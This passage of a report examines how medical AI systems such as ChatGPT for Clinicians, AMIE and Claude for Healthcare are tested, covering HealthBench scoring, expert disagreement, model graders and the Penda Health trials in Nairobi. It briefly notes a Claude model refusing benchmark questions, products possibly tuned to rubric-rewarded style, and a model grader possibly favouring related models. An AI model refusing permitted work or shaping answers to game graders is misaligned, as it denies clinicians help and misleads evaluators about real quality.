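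OpenAI's mental health clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, about as often as GDPval's graders. In PRBench, two experts marking the same answers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement, even though independent experts had accepted nearly all the criteria as valid. Kappa discounts agreement by chance, so it can't be compared directly with the percentages. Lawyers can agree that an answer should explain the main risk to the client and still disagree about whether a vague sentence does so.

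Developers usually deal with disagreement between experts by asking more of them. OpenAI used several stages of physician review for HealthBench Professional. To test whether ChatGPT for Clinicians cited the right sources, it had three physicians independently choose the correct citations for each of 355 examples. Extra raters help most when the disagreement comes from carelessness or chance, and less when two reasonable schools of practice differ, because a majority vote then hides the minority's view. In the original HealthBench data, 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, so there was no majority when they disagreed.

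### Who chooses the experts, and whom they represent

Developers and their suppliers decide who counts as an expert. They have good reasons to screen applicants, but chatbot interviews and tests written by the company may favor people who already share the company's idea of a good answer. Developers also decide which of the experts' contributions to use, as OpenAI did when it reduced 15,079 conversations to 525.

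OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) refers to physicians who "have practiced in" 60 countries, which could include a doctor who worked in Kenya years ago and now lives in Boston. With about 260 physicians across 60 countries and 26 specialties, the network almost certainly has nobody for most combinations of country and specialty, such as a kidney specialist in Peru. Physicians also can't fully represent patients, who may care about different things in an answer, including whether they can afford what it recommends.

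Benchmarks can also miss local guidelines and languages. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, reports that HealthBench is written in English and does not cover guidelines specific to China. PRBench's tasks involve 114 countries and territories, but experts also wrote all its questions in English. A model could do well on its questions about Brazilian law and still serve a Brazilian client badly in Portuguese.

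The public also needs to know whether these experts can speak freely when they think a model is unsafe. OpenAI's announcements about the physician network do not cover this. When the company opened a general red-teaming network in 2023, it warned applicants that projects often involved non-disclosure agreements. El Chmouri's source on Project Mercury asked not to be named because the information was not public. Contractors who depend on a supplier for their next assignment may keep quiet even if nothing formally forbids them to speak.

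Publishing the data partly makes up for this, because outsiders can then do the criticizing. Borgohain and Mariathas could measure disagreement among physicians only because OpenAI had released their individual marks. OpenAI has also named physicians who worked on HealthBench, so readers can see which hospitals they came from.

### When the same experts shape training and tests

An OpenAI spokesperson told the trade publication Becker's that many of the physicians who helped develop ChatGPT Health had also worked on the HealthBench benchmark (*The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*). According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, the physicians helped define the benchmark's criteria, wrote its rubrics and checked the model grader against human judgment.

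Using the same network of physicians to give training feedback and write test rubrics can inflate a model's score, even if nobody trains the model on the test questions. If the physicians prefer long answers with many warnings, their feedback will teach the model to write such answers and their rubrics will reward it for doing so. A patient who needed one clear instruction might be worse off. If the whole group overlooks a danger, the model may never learn about it and the test will not reveal the failure.

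OpenAI's mental health results show why a separate check is useful. On an automated test built around the company's guides, the updated GPT-5 gave acceptable responses to 92% of difficult conversations, compared with 27% for the version from two months earlier, so failures fell by almost nine-tenths. When clinicians compared the updated model with GPT-4o, they found 39% fewer undesired responses. The two comparisons used different older models and different conversations, so it is unclear whether the automated test exaggerated the improvement, or by how much. But the clinicians' figure is safer to rely on because it does not depend on a grader applying the same guides that shaped the model, although the clinicians came from OpenAI's own network.

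In its June 2026 comparison of ChatGPT with doctors, OpenAI had one group of physicians write responses and a separate panel judge them against the model's. This kept the physicians from judging their own responses, though OpenAI still chose both groups.

OpenAI also points to outside evaluations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* notes that OpenAI's product came first on a benchmark the company had built, and that the company cited two third-party projects, Medmarks and Stanford's MedHELM, in its defense. But Medmarks includes HealthBench, so part of its results still depends on rubrics from OpenAI's physicians.

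Data companies have a conflict of interest of their own. Mercor sells experts' work to developers and also publishes benchmarks that compare those developers' models. For one of these benchmarks, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), investment banking analysts, consultants and corporate lawyers created 480 tasks that require an agent to work through files and software. Developers now use the benchmark to promote their models, as in *Apodex 1.1* (2026). A model may have an advantage on Mercor's test if its developer has bought many similar tasks from Mercor, even if the developer never bought the test questions themselves. micro1 (2026), a competitor, also offers lawyers' judgment both to companies training models and to customers who want AI agents evaluated.

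Publishing a rubric lets outsiders check it, but it also lets developers train on it, deliberately or by accident. Scale AI released all 1,100 PRBench tasks and kept another set private to detect models that had already seen the public tasks. In an earlier benchmark, Mercor kept all 400 scored cases private and released 100 separate examples (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Productivity Index*). This makes it harder to train on the test, but lawyers outside Mercor cannot check a scored rubric they suspect is wrong.

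## How are medical products tested before release?

Before releasing a medical product, developers mostly test the model by giving it written cases and scoring its replies against rubrics. OpenAI also asks physicians to try to make its models fail and to use the finished product for their own work, and Google has had actors play patients in simulated consultations. OpenAI has published more of this testing than its competitors, and outside researchers have studied its benchmark, HealthBench, in detail.

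### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 with 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 grading criteria from 262 physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the model being tested writes the next reply. The median conversation has 11 criteria.

OpenAI sorts the conversations into seven themes: emergencies, missing context, global health, tasks with health data, uncertainty, depth of answer, and matching the user's expertise. It assigns each criterion to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality, and instruction following. A developer can use these labels to find out, for example, that a model explains clearly but rarely asks for missing information.

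Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out the scoring step by step. Each criterion is worth between minus 10 and plus 10 points, and the negative ones describe things a reply should not do. The score for one reply is:

score = points for all criteria the reply meets ÷ total positive points available

Suppose a user asks about ibuprofen for back pain, and the rubric has three criteria. The reply earns 7 points for asking about other medicines. It doesn't explain how to take the drug with food, so it misses the 3 points available for that. It loses 4 points for telling the user to keep taking ibuprofen for weeks without seeing a doctor. The score is (7 − 4) / 10 = 0.3. The denominator is the total of the positive points only, so a reply that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1.

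Good points can offset bad ones in this system. If the reply had also mentioned food, it would have scored 0.6 even with the bad advice. *ClinConsensus*, the Chinese benchmark, instead requires a reply to cover enough of the criteria together to reach a threshold.

Physicians can limit the problem by penalizing dangerous failures heavily. In one case from Ravichandran and colleagues, a clinician writes that a patient with hemophilia, a disorder in which blood does not clot normally, is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and has falling blood pressure. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician in the first sentence or two to call for help, and deducts 10 for failing to direct them to emergency help. It also gives 7 points for recommending fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. The reply, from an assistant made by the researchers' own company, recommended fluids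 but did not mention calling for help or give a dose. It earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, or −0.12, which is 20 points lower than if it had included the call for help.

HealthBench reports scores between 0 and 1, so negative scores have to be adjusted. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) write in *JHealthBench-L* that the benchmark averages all the cases first and then raises the average to 0 if it is negative. Ravichandran and colleagues' code instead raises each negative case score to 0 before averaging. If the hemophilia reply and a reply worth 0.6 were the whole test, the first method would give 0.24 and the second 0.30. Under the second method, a dangerous reply lowers the average no more than a useless one does, and the result is never lower than under the first. HealthBench scores calculated in different ways are therefore not comparable.

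Scores also depend on which part of the benchmark a developer reports. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses only the shared criteria for critical behaviors. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that were especially difficult for models. OpenAI reported that the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 67.2% on the full set, 95.7% on Consensus and 46.2% on Hard. GPT-4o had scored 32.0% on the full set and 0.0% on Hard.

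### Whether the points reflect medical importance

A benchmark's overall score is only as reliable as the criteria and weights used to calculate it. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a competing benchmark, criticizes HealthBench for not requiring its physicians to explain why they ranked one criterion above another or to link the criteria to medical evidence. *GAPS* generates its criteria from clinical guidelines, so each criterion is easier to trace to a source. But guidelines don't cover everything a patient might ask, and a physician's judgment may be the best evidence available for the rest.

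Weights matter because models can do well on minor criteria and badly on important ones. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five deliberately difficult cases with 184 criteria. The models met 80% to 90% of the least important criteria but only 32% to 42% of the most critical ones. Five cases are too few to generalize from, and clinicians may have given the most weight to the hardest points. But a buyer should still ask for separate results on the critical criteria, because an overall average would hide this kind of gap.

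Grading criteria that are right in one country can also be wrong in another. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, replacing foreign ambulance numbers with 119 and American blood pressure categories with Japanese ones. They ran 18 models on the adapted version and on a plain machine translation, and the models' ranking barely changed. But on the criteria the team had modified, grades differed between the two versions 17.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% from inconsistent re-grading alone. Under the translated criteria, advice that was correct in Japan sometimes lost points. A developer could use the translated version to choose the right model and still misjudge which answers would be wrong for Japanese patients.

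### The model grader and its agreement with physicians

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the model grader. It received the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and classified the reply as meeting that criterion or not. To validate the grader, OpenAI compared its grades with physicians' grades on the shared criteria.

Borgohain and Mariathas report a macro F1 score of 0.709 as their main result. An F1 score combines how often the grader was right when it marked a reply as meeting a criterion with what share of the replies that met the criterion it found. Macro F1 averages the F1 score for "met" with the one for "not met", and a perfect score is 1. A grader that always answered "met" would therefore score only about 0.44, even though it would agree with 77% of the physicians' marks.

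A score of 0.709 is far from perfect, but the grader was about as good a substitute for a physician as another physician would have been. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both between two physicians and between the grader and a physician. This validation covers only the shared criteria, so it gives less assurance about the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, some of which require specialist knowledge to mark.

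### The worst of several answers

A model can give different answers to the same question because it chooses its words partly at random. An average score over many questions does not show this variation, so OpenAI also measured "worst at k", which is the expected score of the worst reply when a model answers the same question k times.

Suppose a model answers one question ten times, and nine replies score 0.9 while one scores 0.1. The average is 0.82. Five replies picked at random have a 50% chance of including the bad one, so their lowest score averages 0.5, which is the worst at 5. Worst at 10 is 0.1. Few patients will ask the same question ten times, but thousands may ask nearly the same question once, and some of them will get the bad reply.

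*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a 2025 survey, reports that performance on HealthBench dropped by a third in the worst case. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) found a similar drop when models answered 60 cases ten times each. Scored on the worst of the ten answers, the most stable model, a specialized medical one, lost about a third of its score, and Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B lost two-thirds. These models are old by now, and newer ones may be more consistent, but the results are still a reason for hospitals to ask for repeated runs and to look at the worst replies as well as the average.

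### HealthBench Professional and physician red-teaming

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 cases covering the work clinicians do with a chatbot: consultations about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that the original HealthBench mostly reflects situations outside health systems.

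About a third of the cases come from red-teaming by physicians, according to The Decoder. A physician might, for instance, list the same drug twice under its brand name and its generic name to see whether the model warns about a double dose. If the model misses the duplication, the developer can work on the weakness and keep the conversation as a test for later models. HIT Consultant reported that the red-teaming before the launch of ChatGPT for Healthcare focused on whether GPT-5.2 retrieved trustworthy information and reasoned safely.

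Red-teaming shows that a failure is possible but not how often it happens in practice. OpenAI also gave the hardest conversations 3.5 times their normal share of HealthBench Professional. A score of 60 therefore does not mean that 40% of a clinician's ordinary questions will get bad answers. The difficult cases are meant to distinguish good models from slightly better ones, which the original HealthBench no longer does well. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares medical benchmarks, tested eight very different models on the original and dropped it because the standard deviation of their scores was 4 points or less.

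The table combines the launch results with those that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September.

| System | Score | Published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | April 2026 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | April 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | September 2026 |
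| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 | September 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 | September 2026 |

The system card for Astra gives a slightly higher score, 64.7. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and substituted Opus 5 when Fable 5.1 refused to answer, so the score for Fable 5.1 is partly based on Opus 5's answers.

The physicians answered questions in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access. They scored 43.7, but the rubrics reward complete written answers to chat messages, which doctors rarely write, so the score doesn't mean they get most of medicine wrong. OpenAI acknowledged this problem when it compared models with physicians on the original HealthBench, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A specialist who replies to a colleague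 in two correct sentences may lose points for leaving out what the colleague already knew. The comparison is good evidence that the models write fuller answers, but much weaker evidence that they would make better decisions about a patient.

*InclusionMed* also ran HealthBench Professional on newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and sorted the results by type of task. The ten strongest models in its overall index had a median score of 69.1 for communicating with patients, but only 47.0 for medical calculations and 48.8 for safety and ethics. Safety scores ranged from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra, a much wider spread than in any other category of expertise. Some categories are small, so the exact figures are uncertain. Most of the models did worst on criteria about gathering or clarifying information, which matters when, for example,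 a patient has not mentioned taking a blood thinner.

### What the product adds to the model

ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 10.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 alone, although it runs on the same model. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, said in *OpenAI Made a Special ChatGPT for Your Doctor* that the product puts GPT-5.4 in a separate "harness", a set of custom tools around the model. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*, the tools include a search tool for peer-reviewed medical literature, web searches limited to trusted sources such as medical societies, and purpose-built citation tools.

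In April 2026, the surrounding software raised the score much more than the previous few models had. GPT-5 scored 46.2 on the benchmark, GPT-5.2 scored 45.9 and GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, a rise of 1.9 points over the series. As with the Stanford discharge summaries, a hospital that buys access to the model alone should not expect the product's results.

The gap does not show which part of the software helped. Better sources could have made the answers more accurate, which would benefit patients. But the product's instructions could also have made its answers fit the style OpenAI's rubrics reward, which might not benefit anyone. OpenAI could separate these effects by testing the product without the search tool, and the bare model with the search tool but without the other instructions.

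The gap also makes the comparison with competitors look more impressive than it is, because OpenAI compared its finished product with other companies' bare models. As a bare model, GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.7 by only 1.1 points, too little to matter much on 525 cases. A fairer comparison would have included other medical products with their own search tools. By September the bare GPT-6 Astra had overtaken the April product, so a product's advantage over bare models can disappear within months unless its maker keeps upgrading the model inside it.

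### The test of 6,924 conversations

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians, its physician advisers held 6,924 conversations with the product and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. Unlike benchmarks, this tested the finished product on real work.

The remaining 0.4% is about 28 conversations, if each received a single rating. Because OpenAI rounded the percentage, the true number could be anywhere from about 25 to 31. The severity of the failures matters more than the exact count, but the published figure would count a slightly outdated reference the same as a tenfold error in a child's dose. At the same rate, a million similar conversations with clinicians would produce about 4,000 failures.

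The test was also too small to find rare errors reliably. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains a particular dangerous mistake. OpenAI would have had about a 50% chance (0.9999^6,924) of never seeing it in the 6,924 conversations, though it would happen about 100 times in a million. Even if the advisers had seen no cases of a given error, they could have concluded with 95% confidence only that it occurred less than about once in 2,300 conversations.

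The rating also depends on what the physicians noticed. A doctor who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug interaction is often poorly placed to spot a wrong answer. The advisers also chose their own questions, and tidying up a referral letter is easier than making a difficult diagnosis. In a better test, specialists would have time to check each claim in a random sample of the conversations, and the failures would be published by severity.

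The same product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional. The two results are compatible because the benchmark includes a disproportionate number of hard cases and deducts points for omissions, while the advisers judged mostly ordinary answers for safety and accuracy. A hospital needs both kinds of evidence, but neither shows how often the product makes harmful errors.

In OpenAI's separate citation check on 355 examples, ChatGPT for Clinicians cited the correct sources more often than physicians did. Doctors can check an answer more quickly if it links to the right guideline, but a model can cite the right guideline and still misstate it.

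### Google's simulated consultations with AMIE

In HealthBench, a model reads a conversation that someone else has shaped and writes one reply. A doctor has to decide what to ask, then use the answer to decide what to ask next. Few benchmarks test this. Of the 388 medical benchmarks that *InclusionMed* collected, only 79 involved several rounds of interaction.

Google tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system for diagnostic conversations. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) adapted a common exam for medical students in which actors play patients. They compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians, using 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India.

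For each scenario, an actor had two text-chat consultations, one with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE and the physician then each listed the most likely diagnoses and proposed a plan. Specialist physicians rated the transcripts and plans, also without knowing who produced them. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors, who judged qualities such as politeness and empathy, preferred it on 25 of 26.

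The random order and blinding make this a stronger comparison than a benchmark in which doctors write answers to a prepared conversation. But the format favored AMIE. Physicians can usually see, hear and examine their patients, and most are not used to diagnosing strangers by text message. A model can produce a long, sympathetic message in seconds, while a doctor has to type it. Some raters may also have guessed from the style which consultation was AMIE's.

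Actors are also easier to interview than many patients because they have a script and answer the question they were asked. A real patient may forget to mention a drug, mix up two hospital stays or hide how much they drink. In a follow-up study, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), Google extended the scenarios over several visits, so that AMIE had to adjust treatment as new results came in. Specialists judged its reasoning about treatment at least as good as that of 21 primary care physicians. The study still relied on actors, but Google has since tried AMIE with real patients.

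### What Anthropic published with Claude for Healthcare

Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026, with connections to sources such as the US Medicare program's coverage rules and the standard list of diagnosis codes. The evidence in the announcement was mainly about the underlying model. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 did better than earlier Claude models on simulated medical tasks and on the company's honesty tests, which measure hallucination among other things.

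One of the medical tests was MedAgentBench, which Stanford researchers built. Physicians wrote its 300 tasks, which take place in a simulated hospital record system and include looking up a patient's latest test result and ordering a follow-up. Another was MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a figure such as a risk score. Both are relevant to the product, since an assistant that checks whether an insurer will cover a treatment also has to find facts in a record. But Anthropic published nothing comparable to OpenAI's 6,924 conversations, so a hospital could not tell from the announcement how often clinicians had found the product's answers unsafe.

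Independent results for newer Claude models partly fill this gap. *InclusionMed* tested ten leading models on PhysicianBench, which has 100 tasks in simulated patient records. A model passes a task only if it gets every step right, from finding the data to placing an order and documenting it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 62% and 61% of the tasks. Each task has nearly seven checkpoints on average, so a model that passes 90% of the checkpoints can still fail about half of the tasks. Strict marking makes sense because a correct decision does little for the patient if the order never goes through.

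### Objections to the tests, and the replies

OpenAI's product came first on OpenAI's own benchmark, but OpenAI is unlikely to have got its good results by running the test unfairly. The benchmark is public, and OpenAI has published results on it that do not favor its own models, such as Claude Fable 5's narrow lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in the September table. *InclusionMed* ran the test independently, with OpenAI's scoring rules, and OpenAI's two leading models still took the top two places in all six named specialties.

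But independent runs of HealthBench Professional still use the rubrics from OpenAI's physicians. On PhysicianBench, where OpenAI did not write the tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed only 46%, compared with 62% for Fable 5.1. This reversal does not prove that HealthBench Professional is biased, because it tests advice while PhysicianBench tests completed work in a patient record. Still, a hospital should not choose a general medical assistant based on either benchmark alone. The red-teamed cases in HealthBench Professional may even put OpenAI at a disadvantage. If the physicians were looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, they will have collected more questions that those models get wrong.

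The second objection is that an AI model, GPT-5.4, grades the answers in HealthBench Professional and may be more lenient toward those from closely related models. Detailed criteria reduce this risk, because deciding whether an answer mentions blood thinners takes less subjective judgment than deciding which answer is better. In OpenAI's June 2026 comparison, physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant higher than those of other physicians on accuracy, completeness and communication, among other things. They also found that the model missed warning signs less often. The claim that models write better answers than doctors therefore no longer depends only on grading by a model, although OpenAI ran this comparison too.

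Outsiders can now check model graders more easily. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) released a public dataset for testing them, with 9,217 scores that physicians in seven earlier studies gave to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Developers could also use graders from several companies and report where the graders disagree. If an OpenAI grader and a Google grader both rank the same model first, favoritism is a less likely explanation.

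A long answer covers more of the grading criteria than a short one, and the extra text usually doesn't lower the score unless it triggers a specific penalty. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts each score for answer length before averaging.

The adjustment can probably affect which model comes out ahead. In *InclusionMed*'s results, Claude Opus 5.5 met a larger share of the weighted criteria for accuracy, completeness and practical usefulness than GPT-6 Astra did before the adjustment, but Astra scored higher in every named specialty after it. This is what one would expect if Claude's answers were fuller and longer, though part of the difference may come from how the two measures combine criteria. The value of extra detail depends on the task, since a doctor in an emergency needs the first step at once, while one planning months of treatment may want every option. Developers should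 publish both scores so that buyers can decide how much brevity matters to them.

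## What happens when these systems are tried with real patients?

Two of the best-documented tests of general-purpose models in live care took place in Nairobi, where OpenAI's GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes during patient visits, and in Boston, where Google's AMIE interviewed patients shortly before they saw a doctor. Unlike the actors in AMIE's simulated consultations, these patients had real illnesses, and an error could have harmed them.

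### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, which handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship and usually work without a doctor in the room.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed its tool, AI Consult. The first version, in February 2024, gave clinicians feedback from a language model when they clicked a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

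In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with automatic checks. The electronic record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medications. When a clinician leaves a field after typing in it, the software sends GPT-4o everything entered so far, without the patient's name. The instructions to the model include a summary of clinical guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics and sample alerts. GPT-4o returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green appears as a check mark. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red, for safety-critical problems, opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can reject the advice.

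Clinicians who see too many alerts stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Much of Penda's work on the tool went into preventing it. An early design checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In another design, acknowledging one red alert set off a new check, which could trap the clinician in a series of pop-ups. Penda fixed both problems. It also relaxed red alerts for incomplete patient histories, while keeping them for missing vital signs such as pulse and temperature, and stopped the model from calling for tests that the clinics did not offer. Penda rewrote the software to return answers in under three seconds on average, because clinicians could not act on late advice.

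Even so, clinicians who could see the alerts at first left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as colleagues for whom the tool ran with its alerts hidden. Penda then coached its clinicians, appointed a champion in each clinic and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others. Penda and OpenAI therefore studied the software together with a management campaign.

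### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, although their two groups add up to 39,579. For the main results, 108 physicians reviewed the notes from a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment on five-point scales, where the bottom two scores meant a clinically meaningful error.

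After the coaching started, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. This implies that raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so most of these errors remained. In the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could easily have been chance.

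The random assignment makes it likely that the tool caused the improvement in the notes. But the raters saw only what clinicians had written, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. For example, a clinician might ask a mother whether her child has been vomiting but not record the answer. If the clinician adds it after AI Consult points out the gap, the rating for the history will go up although the care was the same. This could explain part of the 32% fall in history-taking errors, but it is a less convincing explanation for the fall in inappropriate prescriptions.

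Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the notes. The models' ratings showed 19% to 22% fewer treatment errors, a larger effect than in the physicians' ratings. One possible reason is that feedback from a language model had led the clinicians to write the kind of note that language models rate highly.

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients' reactions can be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted.

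Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and two of them concerned deaths. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who did not have access to AI Consult. The tool was running in the background, where the clinician could not see it, and had flagged the need for a closer examination. In the other case, the tool recommended oxygen for an infant who later died, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but it missed problems in three cases, including a prescription for a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

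OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physician raters, so a test by a more independent team was valuable.

### The randomized trial of treatment failure

That test began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports the results. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

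The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing who had used the tool, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

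Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were 23% lower with the tool, an odds ratio of 0.77. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

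The raw rates and the adjusted ratio can point in opposite directions if the two groups' patients come from different clinics. In this invented example, the tool lowers the failure rate in both clinics:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, where failure is common | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, where failure is rare | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
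| Both clinics together | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The combined rate is higher with the tool only because most of its patients came from Clinic A. An adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within each clinic and then combines the results.

The real trial had a similar imbalance because the researchers randomized clinicians, each of whom had about 90 patients. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group but only 9% of those in the control group. Another, Pipeline, supplied 2% of the AI Consult group and 13% of the control group. The adjusted ratio is therefore the better estimate, although it depends on a statistical model. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favored the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than 14 independent estimates would be, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate toward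 the overall average.

The trial's best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. This makes a very large benefit unlikely, but is consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

### Good advice that clinicians only partly followed

The results for the notes were clearer. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, and running the model cost 4 cents. But the researchers decided to analyze these costs only after the trial, and they left out the cost of building and maintaining the software.

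The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. They rated 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 1.1% clearly so. Together, these make up about one red alert in 24, which is a low rate for a tool that only advises but would be worrying in one that wrote prescriptions itself.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases (fewer than 200), partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's decision justified in only 28.4% of cases. Most of the decisions they considered unjustified must have involved rejecting at least part of the advice, because clinicians followed all of it in so few cases. Clinicians often set aside the tool's most urgent advice, which may be one reason its effect on patients was hard to see in the trial.

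### Why better notes need not mean healthier patients

Some of the improvement may be only on paper, as in the example of the mother and child. Better care may also make no difference to the outcome. Many people who visit a primary care clinic would recover whatever the clinician prescribed, and patients may not take the medicine they need. At Penda, about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure even without the tool, which left little room for improvement.

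Other benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described one such case to the US broadcaster NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). A four-month-old boy had a fever and a stuffy nose, and Njeri thought it was a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. Njeri listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, the cold would probably have cleared up within two weeks, and a trial like this one would have counted the visit as a success unless someone had found the defect in that time.

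The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect. Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could exchange ideas. During the earlier study, clinicians with AI Consult had started to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared, and any who then joined the trial's control group would have kept those habits. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, so a clinic with weaker supervision might gain more.

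Settling the question would require a much larger trial. Agweyu and colleagues designed theirs to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. With the same assumptions about dropouts and clustering, a trial would need roughly 45,000 patients to reliably detect an odds ratio of 0.77. For hospitalizations and deaths, which matter more but are rarer, the researchers estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Enrolling that many at the Penda trial's pace would take more than three years.

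Rare harms raise the same problem. The trial recorded 27 hospitalizations and 6 deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. That is reassuring about common, serious harm, but a fatal error that happens once in 20,000 visits would probably not have occurred during the trial.

### AMIE at a Boston clinic

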